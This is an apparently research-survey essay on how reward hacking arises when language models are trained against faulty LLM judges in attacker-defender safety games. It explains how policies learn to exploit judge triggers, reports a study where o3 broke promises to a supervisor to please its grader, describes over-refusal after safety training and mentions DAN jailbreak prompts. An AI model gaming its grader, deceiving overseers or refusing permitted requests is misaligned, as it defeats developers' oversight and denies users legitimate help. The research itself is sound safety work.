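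A strong defender creates the same problem for the attacker, which learns more from the judge's mistakes as the defender improves. Suppose the judge catches every successful attack and mistakenly rewards 1% of the failed ones. When 20% of attacks succeed, these mistakes supply about 4% of the attacker's rewards. When only 2% succeed, they supply about a third. Each reward also has more effect on training by then, because most groups contain none.

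### A threshold for learning from a faulty judge

Exposure describes single patterns. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether a judge's errors as a whole only slow learning down or can reverse it. Their simplest model has one policy and two kinds of answer, good and bad. The judge accepts good answers at the true-positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at the FPR. The difference,

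J = TPR − FPR,

is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often, and negative for one that prefers bad answers.

Under group-based training, the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and a policy whose answers are half good and half bad. The judge accepts 60% of all answers, so σ is about 0.49. Good answers get an average advantage of +0.61 and bad ones −0.61, a gap of 1.22, which equals 0.6/0.49. If *p* is the share of bad answers and η the learning rate, *p* changes over time at the rate

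−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Bad answers die out when J is positive, take over when it is negative, and show no systematic change when it is zero. As long as J is positive, the model predicts that a noisier judge only delays the result, which answers the question in the title. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped some of the test results at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

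Noise still lowers accuracy when training is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, final accuracy in these experiments was 16.0% when most errors were rejections of good answers and 14.6% when most were acceptances of bad ones, compared with 20.8% without errors. They also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though J was 0.4.

The larger problem is that the two-answer model gives every bad answer the same chance of acceptance. Real judges accept some kinds of bad answer far more often than others, and a policy can change which kinds it writes. Rad and colleagues note that TPR and FPR may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. An invented case with two kinds of bad answer shows how much these differences in acceptance matter.

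| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 50% | 90% |
| ordinary mistake | 49% | 10% |
| trick | 1% | 100% |

At the start, the judge accepts about 12% of bad answers, so J is 0.78 and learning looks safe. The judge accepts 51% of all answers. Correct answers and tricks are both accepted more often than that, so both become more common as ordinary mistakes become rarer. But tricks then make up more and more of the remaining bad answers, and the FPR climbs towards 100%. If each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its acceptance rate is above or below the average, accuracy rises from 50% to about 96%, peaks when J reaches zero, and then falls towards zero as tricks replace correct answers. J falls below zero because the policy changes what it writes, while the judge's acceptance rate for each kind of answer stays the same.

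This reproduces the rise and fall of true quality described in the previous section, and measuring J before training does not predict it. In Wang's runs with the Qwen2.5-3B judge and the smaller policy, for example, the rise in FPR lowered J from 0.53 to at most 0.14.

The collapse in the invented example also depends on the judge rejecting some correct answers. If the judge accepted all of them, the trick could at best match the reward for answering correctly. Even then, training might favour the trick in practice, because the same "{" works on every problem, whereas the model has to work out a correct answer each time.

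### Errors that a policy doesn't seek out

Some false positives do little damage even when they never change. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied them in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and they pass every time. The judge here is a set of tests rather than a model, but a policy could still exploit its lasting errors.

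Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, and another used about a hundred additional tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the policies trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both groups improved on the original model. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives was already at its long-run level in the first steps and did not grow, even when training continued to twice the length. It stayed flat in a second family of models and declined in a third.

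A check before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept rewarding existing mistakes without teaching the policy to look for more. Only 47.57% of the supposed false positives were wrong code, and the rest reflected problems with the additional tests.

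Youden's index is consistent with this result, since J stayed positive and the policies kept learning, but it doesn't explain why the policies didn't lower J. The most likely reason is that the errors had no common pattern for the policies to learn. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on the next, and in the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different. The experiment also used small models and short training, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models.

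Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction across their 58 studies, finding that an error's effect depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Their clearest evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who added artificial errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage followed the trigger's initial frequency times the advantage it brought, which is close to exposure adjusted for the group's average.

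Safety judges seem to make both kinds of error. Misreading one unusual chemical name is like a leaky test and affects only a few prompts. Treating an opening refusal or a fictional frame as a sign of safety is more like the "python" trigger, because the same disguise can cover many different requests. By this reasoning, developers should worry most about errors that a single writing habit can trigger across many prompts, even if those errors are rare on a test set.

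### Models that aim at the judge

So far, the policy has found the judge's errors by accident and repeated what was rewarded. A capable model could also work out what its judge is likely to reward and write that deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the paper's word for the judge) and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

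*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by driving in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model would be seeking reward without hacking it if it considered faking its test results, decided that a grader would probably notice, and did the work properly.

Behaviour alone rarely reveals the difference, because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which state that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped.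 If *R* is how often a copy behaves in a certain way, the measure is

R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what another party wants, because when an earlier version described one party's wishes at a time, models assumed the other parties wanted the same thing.

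The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training, though unevenly across tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run, so it had mostly become more responsive to the grader.

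Training a model to exploit flawed rewards had a similar effect. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version taught to reward-hack shifted by 86. A policy that at first finds a judge's errors by chance might in this way learn to look for them.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find that the training had the same effect.

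The difference may be partly due to how varied the training was, although neither experiment tested this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such explanations. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This may be because following the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments, as Højmark and colleagues point out. If 10,000 training steps cover 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced in 100 steps, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000.

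Attacker–defender training may have the same tendency, since the attacker keeps varying the prompts while one judge scores all the responses. This is again an inference, because these studies trained no opposing players. The tendency would also make exposure less useful as a warning. Exposure depends on how often the starting policy writes a pattern, but a model that reasons about its judge could start writing a pattern it had never tried as soon as it predicted that the judge would accept it.

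Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away. A competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model with the right aims when the grader's scores match what the developers want, and higher when they don't, so the grader's errors push training towards reward-seeking.

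## Comparisons, gates and panels of judges

A developer who can't fix a judge's errors can still change how its verdicts become rewards. The judge can compare two responses instead of scoring each one, a failed condition can cancel the rest of the reward, or several judges can vote. These changes don't correct the judges themselves, so they help only if they reduce the reward a model can get by exploiting the judges' errors.

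### Choosing the better of two responses

Paulus and colleagues built AdvGame around comparisons because they expect a judge to be more reliable at picking the better of two responses than at scoring a single response. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, the defender writes two responses to each, and the judge gives up to five verdicts.

The first two verdicts check whether each prompt is faithful, meaning that it keeps the seed's meaning. AdvGame needs this check because the defender gets only the attacker's prompt, while the judge compares responses using only the seed. Suppose the seed asks how to bake a cake and the attacker sends a question about bicycles. The defender answers helpfully, but the response looks like an evasion of the cake question, so the attacker would get credit for a needless refusal that never happened. An unfaithful prompt therefore always loses to a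 faithful one, and the defender learns nothing from its responses to unfaithful prompts.

The next two verdicts train the defender. If the seed is harmless, the response that helps more directly wins. If the seed is harmful, the better deflection wins. A deflection withholds what the person asked for but still engages with them, for example by offering safe information on a related subject.

The judge's last verdict trains the attacker. The judge compares the defender's winning response to each prompt, using the opposite criterion. For a harmful seed, the prompt that drew more compliance wins, and for a harmless seed, the prompt that drew more deflection wins.

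### Why gibberish shouldn't count as a win

Self-RedTeam gives its attacker the defender's reward with the sign reversed. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

AdvGame's scoring instructions show how this would happen. The judge rates deflection from 0 to 10, and the lowest band, 0 to 2, covers both unreadable text and a direct answer to the request. The scores below are invented but fit those bands.

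| Response to a harmful request | Deflection score | Attacker's reward, sign reversed | Attacker's standing in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe redirection | 9 | −9 | loses |
| plain refusal | 4 | −4 | loses |
| harmful answer | 0 | 0 | wins |
| gibberish | 0 | 0 | loses |

With the sign reversed, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, and gibberish may be easier to provoke. AdvGame's rule requires the response to comply with the request.

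This makes the game non-zero-sum, which might also help with missed harms. In the earlier invented game, the attacker lost reward whenever the judge missed a harm, so it learned to avoid the prompts that exposed the problem. In AdvGame, the judge could rate a harmful answer in a cautious style as a deflection in one verdict and as compliance in the other. Both players would then gain, so the attacker would keep sending the prompt. The defender would still learn the wrong thing, but the failure would stay visible in the training exchanges. No experiment has tested this, and it requires the same model to give two different verdicts.

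### The test against single scores

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the defender with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, then repeated the run with a judge that scored one response at a time. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on three sets of attacks. HarmBench here refers to the benchmark's ready-made jailbreak attacks, and DAN is a collection built around "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its rules.

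| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| trained with comparisons | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| trained with single scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

Single scores roughly doubled or tripled the attack success rate, and general usefulness fell too. The training curves made single scores look better because both players earned higher rewards, but each run used its own judge, so the rewards aren't comparable.

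The researchers think the result supports the idea that single scores are easier to exploit, but they don't claim that this always holds, and they suggest that better reward models might solve part of the problem. A choice unrelated to the judge can also evidently matter more than whether the judge gives comparisons or single scores. AdvGame normally generates its training text with a running average of each model's recent weights. When the researchers used the current weights instead, the ASR rose even further, to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. In a version of AdvGame trained with the group-based method, comparisons again improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness, so the main results for that version use single scores.

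Comparisons more likely help because the judge sees the responses side by side, and can detect differences it would miss in separate readings, than because they correct for inconsistent scoring across prompts. A comparison does cancel any error that raises both scores equally, but group-based training already does this by subtracting the group's average.

Seeing them side by side doesn't remove a preference for the wrong feature, and training can amplify a weak one. AdvGame trains on the judge's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). Suppose the judge prefers response A to response B with probability *P*. At the optimum, training multiplies the original model's odds of A against B by

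(P / (1 − P))^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. AdvGame sets β to 0.1. If the judge chooses an apologetic response over an equally good plain one just 60% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. The judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested often had much stronger preferences about apologies than that.

The judge's scoring criterion also matters. AdvGame's instructions tell the judge to give a plain refusal of a harmful request 3 to 5 points, and a response that leaks "minor operational details while staying informative" 6 or 7. A judge that follows them perfectly will prefer the small leak. Comparisons also didn't prevent over-refusal. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, though it rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest.

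### Letting one failure cancel the reward

AdvGame's faithfulness check works as a gate, because no other merit can make up for failing it. *CHASE* builds a softer gate into its attacker's reward by multiplying two scores:

reward = bypass × intent, with bypass = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2.

Here *r* is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 if it doesn't, *s* is how specific the harmful information is, and *c* is how convincing the response is. Intent is how fully the response serves the original seed. All the scores lie between 0 and 1.

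The product is meant to prevent intent drift, in which the attacker rewrites a request until the defender has no reason to refuse. The following scores are invented.

| Attack | Bypass | Intent | Average of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the intent and draws a vague answer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| drifts to an easier topic and draws a full answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
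| meets a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is a sum or an average, drifting pays best. With a product, the faithful attack earns more than twice as much.

Group-based training weakens this protection. *CHASE* has its attacker write eight prompts per seed. If six are refused and the other two are the attacks in the table, the faithful attack gets an advantage of +2.42 and the drifted one still gets +0.71. If seven are refused and only the drifted attack gets through, its advantage is about +2.6, the same as a complete success would have received. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward, so a drifted attack can earn credit with any product above zero.

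An intent judge can't be relied on to give exact zeros. When checked against human ratings, the *CHASE* judge was off by 0.169 on average, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The human ratings were uncertain too. Three of the paper's authors provided them, and pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.47 to 0.70.

The later rounds of *CHASE* fit this concern. Over three rounds of training, the share of attacks that got past the defender rose from 51% to 76%, but the average rating for how convincing the resulting answers were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. *CHASE* interprets this as the gate working, since the attacker could no longer produce bypasses that were both successful and faithful. Strong reinforcement of small rewards would also produce this pattern once large rewards had become rare. The paper has no run with an additive reward, so it can't show how much the product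 contributed to either outcome.

The defender became more robust. Against five attack methods that weren't used in training, the average harm score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one round and 0.115 after three. But the first-round defender complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and with 8% of those set in games or fiction. The attacker had settled on fictional framings, and the defender learned to refuse them. A gate on intent doesn't prevent that, because a prompt can be framed as fiction and still have the same harmful intent.

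### Products inside, sums outside

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also train an attacker and a defender with the group-based method, but they give the attacker two separate rewards. GPT-4.1 scores each ingredient from 0 to 10:

attack reward = match with the objective × (harm + detail) / 200

prompt reward = faithfulness × (use of the assigned strategy + fluency) / 200.

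An off-topic response makes the first reward zero and an unfaithful prompt makes the second zero, so neither gives much reward for drift. The terms inside the brackets are added, so a high score on one can still make up for a low score on the other. A response that is fully on topic and very detailed but harmless scores 10 × (0 + 10) / 200 = 0.5. The defender's reward on harmful objectives is 1 minus the attack reward, so the defender gets 0.5 for this response and 1 for a bare refusal. As in Self-RedTeam, refusing is rewarded more than offering safe information.

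The two rewards are normalized separately within each group and then added, with half as much weight on the prompt reward. The sum lets a well-written attack earn some reward even when it fails. If the defender refuses all eight attacks, *CHASE*'s product gives every attack zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Under the sum, the attacker keeps learning, but only to write attacks that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

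Bullwinkel and colleagues add two fixed rules as further gates. The prompt reward is set to zero if code blocks, headings or numbered lists suggest that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself, which was a common failure in training on longer conversations. The defender's reward is set to zero if the defender answers an English request with more than 30% non-Latin letters, because switching languages would be an easy way to evade the judge. Rules like these don't depend on a model's judgment, but they only stop exploits that someone has thought of.

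Bullwinkel and colleagues used single scores throughout, and their defender came close to AdvGame's on some tests. Trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the same Qwen2.5-7B model had an ASR of 4.7% on HarmBench, 21.2% on WildJailbreak and 24.0% on DAN. It also complied with 93.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame, but this gap comes from how the two groups measured compliance. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the AdvGame figures from the original paper, where the untrained model complied with 82.4% of the prompts. In their own tests, it complied with 95.6%, so both methods changed compliance by no more than about two points. The ASR figures are also hard to compare, because the untrained model's ASR on HarmBench was 31.6% in one paper and 18.8% in the other.

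They also tried adding the rewards before normalizing them. Over three random seeds, the average ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 30.4%, but with standard deviations of 5.4 and 14.9 points, chance could explain the difference. This test compares ways of combining the two rewards. Like *CHASE*, the paper doesn't compare a product with a sum within a single reward.

### What a vote can correct

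Using several judges is the most familiar way to deal with unreliable ones. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

so a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same responses, the vote is wrong 20% of the time and the extra judges add nothing. Real panels fall in between. If the judges share an error on 10% of responses and make the rest of their errors independently, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time, and no number of further judges with the same blind spot can bring that below 10%.

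*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple equation that helps explain why training makes this worse:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise.

Averaging over many judges reduces only noise, meaning errors unrelated to any feature of the response. A policy can still learn to trigger a bias that the judges share.

A panel also changes which error earns the most reward. For example, one pattern might fool the first judge 90% of the time and each of two others 5% of the time, independently, while another pattern fools all three together 40% of the time. If the first judge alone sets the reward, the first pattern is accepted more than twice as often as the second. With a majority vote, the first pattern's acceptance rate drops to 8.8%, while the second's stays at 40% because the judges share the error. If the starting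 policy writes both patterns equally often, training with the panel should find the second one first.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

A panel of reward models is usually called an ensemble, and its scores can be combined in several ways. Averaging weights all the scores equally. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, typically a multiple of the variance. The table applies these three rules to invented scores, with a multiple of 1.

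| Response | Scores from three judges | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| fools two judges | 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging ranks the response that fools two judges above the honest one, while the two cautious rules reject the response that fools two judges. All three rules select the response that fools every judge.

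The early experiments trained or selected from one policy at a time and used a larger gold reward model as the standard of truth. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the rules with small reward models, some with only 44 million parameters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a KL divergence of about 8.4, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, but the average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

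In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed of their final training. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later gave this a formal basis by showing that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward. The exploitation disappears if that average equals the true reward, but the policy adopts any bias the members share.

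Running separate reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three of them with one model that had three output layers, and found that a policy reached about the same gold score with either. This result may partly reflect a limitation of the test. The judges had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion, but all came from the OPT family. If the policy exploited an error shared by the whole family, the gold score would rise along with the judges' scores, and the test would not detect the error.

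More recent work suggests that even judges from different developers aren't diverse enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to solve GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Four models judged its solutions: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log probability that the judges gave to "Yes" when asked about the solution. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

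The result is more striking because the reward averaged the judges' log probabilities. A very low probability from one judge reduces this average far more than it would reduce an average of the probabilities themselves. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.68, but the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29. The policy therefore probably found solutions that none of the four strongly rejected. A weakness of the design is that the policy was also one of the judges, and its verdicts could change as it trained.

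### Asking a stronger judge when the first is unsure

Running a strong judge on every response takes too much compute for many training runs, so developers can reserve it for difficult cases. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to compare most pairs of responses and send the pairs where its uncertainty is high to a language model that reasons before deciding. This gave better results on reward-model benchmarks than sending the same number of pairs at random, and also improved policy training.

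Suppose the fast judge is unsure about a fifth of the pairs and gets 30% of those wrong, but only 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. If a strong judge with a 5% error rate takes over the uncertain fifth, the overall rate falls to 5%. If it takes over a random fifth instead, the rate falls only to 9%. Sending only the uncertain pairs to the strong judge leaves the fast judge's errors on the other pairs uncorrected, and these account for four of the remaining five percentage points.

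After this improvement, four-fifths of the remaining errors are ones the fast judge is confident about. These errors never reach the strong judge, so training can reinforce them without correction. A policy that moves toward responses the fast judge confidently overrates will also trigger fewer calls to the strong judge, and that drop will look like progress. Sending the strong judge a random sample of confident verdicts too would expose the problem, though it would require some extra calls.

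The method also depends on an accurate measure of the judge's uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a judge trained with a suitable loss on the cases it will face automatically becomes calibrated, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Judges made from general-purpose language models are not guaranteed to be calibrated, and they report their uncertainty unreliably. Alternatives include checking whether a judge's answer stays the same after small changes to the input and estimating its uncertainty from its internal activations. Even a calibrated judge may lose its calibration in an attacker–defender game, because the attacker keeps changing the cases.

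### Panels with two players

All of these ensemble and routing experiments trained or selected from a single policy. With two players, scoring one conservatively can mean scoring the other generously. Suppose that three judges each wrongly flag 10% of harmless responses and miss 20% of harmful ones, and that their errors are independent. The panel's error rates then depend on how many judges must flag a response for it to count as harmful.

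| Judges needed to flag a response | False alarms | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| one | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| two | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Under the worst-case rule for the defender (the first row), the defender would almost never get credit for a harmful response. But in a zero-sum game the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the attacker would be rewarded for 27.1% of harmless responses, nearly three times as many as with a single judge.

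Separate rewards, which AdvGame already uses for a different reason, would avoid this conflict. The defender could be rewarded only when no judge flags the response, and the attacker only when all three do, so neither would get a reward when the judges disagree. The attacker would get no reward for almost half of its real successes, which would slow its learning, and both players could still exploit any error that all three judges share.

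## Judges that are retrained during the game

Retraining can correct a judge's mistakes, which panels and gates leave in place. Developers have reason to retrain the judge during the game as well as before it, because the players move toward outputs unlike the judge's training data, and the overoptimization curves show the harm that results when the judge stays fixed. Training on the players' latest outputs might let the judge keep up, provided that something more reliable than the judge labels those outputs.

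### One cycle of updating

In each cycle, the developer collects recent prompts and responses, has them labelled, trains the judge on them, and resumes the game with the new judge. Some systems do this at every training step, others every few hundred steps.

Whether retraining improves the judge depends on where the labels come from. Suppose a judge gives a harmful response an 80% probability of being safe. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, the gradient with respect to the judge's raw score is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the judge's probability and *y* is the label. If the label is the judge's own probability, the gradient is zero and the judge doesn't change. If the label is the judge's verdict, "safe" (*y* = 1), the gradient is −0.2 and the update makes the judge more confident in its mistake. Only a correct label (*y* = 0), which has to come from another source, lowers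 the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a case of this kind in URPO, where a single model acts as both policy and judge. The model often failed to become a reliable judge when it learned only from rewards it had generated itself.

The choice of outputs to collect also affects what the judge learns. As in the earlier invented game, the attacker abandons prompts where the judge misses the harm. A judge retrained on exchanges from late in the game would therefore see few examples of harm it had missed, and would mostly learn to raise fewer false alarms. This is an inference that the experiments below don't test. One way to avoid the problem is to reward a separate model for finding cases that fool the judge.

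### Labels from an exact check

The clearest evidence that updating can prevent a collapse comes from mathematics, with one policy and no opponent. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that sees the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution. In each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem and learns from the judge's scores. The judge then learns from one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, with the loss

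−log σ(r_correct − r_wrong),

which shrinks as the judge scores the correct solution further above the wrong one.

A program called Math-Verify picks a correct solution from the policy's 16 by extracting each final answer and comparing it with the reference. On a test set with 549 correct and 549 wrong solutions, the program accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. It also rejected 204 correct solutions, often because it couldn't parse their format. Its acceptances are therefore trustworthy, but 28% of its rejections were mistakes. For wrong examples, *Cooper* uses an assistant model to rewrite the correct solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, rather than using the policy's rejected solutions. The program then confirms that the new answer doesn't match the reference.

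With a fixed judge, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1.0. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The next table gives average accuracy on five sets of problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
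| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| fixed judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| updated judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.91% for the fixed judge with Qwen, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

The updated judge beat the program by only half a percentage point, so the program alone could have produced nearly all of the improvement. The comparison with the fixed judge is more informative because it shows that reliable labels can keep a judge usable as the policy changes.

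It is less clear why the updates worked, because the judge never trains directly on the wrong solutions that the policy uses to fool it. The program rejects those solutions, so they can't serve as correct examples, and the wrong examples come from the assistant. The updates must have lowered the scores of exploits indirectly, perhaps by teaching the judge to give more weight to the final answer. The updates also have to start early, because the judge skips any problem where none of the 16 solutions passes the program's check. A policy that had already stopped writing real solutions would give the judge nothing to learn from.

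Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a checking program, Math-Verify. Safety has no equivalent program, so the labels have to come from people or other models.

### Labels from a vote

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a trainable judge, called the evaluator, to an attacker–defender game. All three roles start as separate copies of the same Qwen3 model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Training updates the attacker, then the defender, then the evaluator, and repeats.

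The attacker starts with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and nine techniques for disguising them. It attacks several defenders at once, including models from other families, so that it can't specialise in one. It also gets a reward for keeping the request's meaning and a penalty for repeating itself. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a response that is safe and helpful. This gives the defender an incentive to do more than refuse, which Self-RedTeam does not.

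The evaluator has to tell these three kinds of response apart. It learns from exchanges in the attacker's phase, including responses from all the defenders. Several safety models vote on whether each response is safe, and other models then judge whether the safe ones are useful. The table below shows the evaluator's accuracy on 3,000 test responses.

| Evaluator | Before training | After training |
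|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

These figures probably overstate how well the evaluator would do in the game. To build the test set, the researchers asked a model for responses of each kind, labelled them with a second system, and kept only those whose label matched the kind requested. This removes many of the contested cases, which a policy is most likely to exploit.

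The defenders became safer. After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, another safety benchmark. But the paper's main text doesn't compare these results with training against a frozen evaluator, so it's unclear how much the evaluator's training contributed. The only experiment without the three-role loop trains the attacker alone. The 14-billion-parameter evaluator was also right 97% of the time before any training, so a frozen copy might have trained the defender almost as well.

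Among the smaller models, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator still mislabelled 44% of the test responses after training, yet the attack success rate against its defender also fell. This is consistent with the result that a noisy judge can still train a policy as long as it accepts good responses more often than bad ones. But the defender may also have learned to exploit some of the evaluator's errors.

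### Labels from a search for the judge's mistakes

Ordinary play may never bring out a judge's worst errors, so some researchers train or prompt a model to look for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy whose only job is to fool a reward model. They have no gold labels during training and use a second reward model to estimate when the first is wrong. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second, the adversarial policy's reward is

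R₁ − λR₂,

provided that R₁ is above the average score of an ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the reward is much lower.

The weight λ, set to between 8 and 12, makes the search favour responses to which the second model gives low scores. Suppose one response scores 4 and 1 with the two models, and another scores 1 and −2. The gap is 3 in both cases, but only the first response gets positive scores from both models. With λ = 10, the first response earns −6 and the second earns 21. When the researchers weighted the two scores equally, the attack's success rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4% in a test with a gold reward model.

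The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third, which has 340 billion parameters, to responses without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the adversarial response was worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked.

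To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response with an ordinary one, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps, but their best quality improved only slightly. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

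Disagreement between reward models is a good label for low quality only in extreme cases. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 on the adversarial responses but −0.05 on an ordinary policy's responses, where it was almost useless for judging quality. This helps explain why the researchers use disagreement to find training examples but advise against using it as a penalty on every response.

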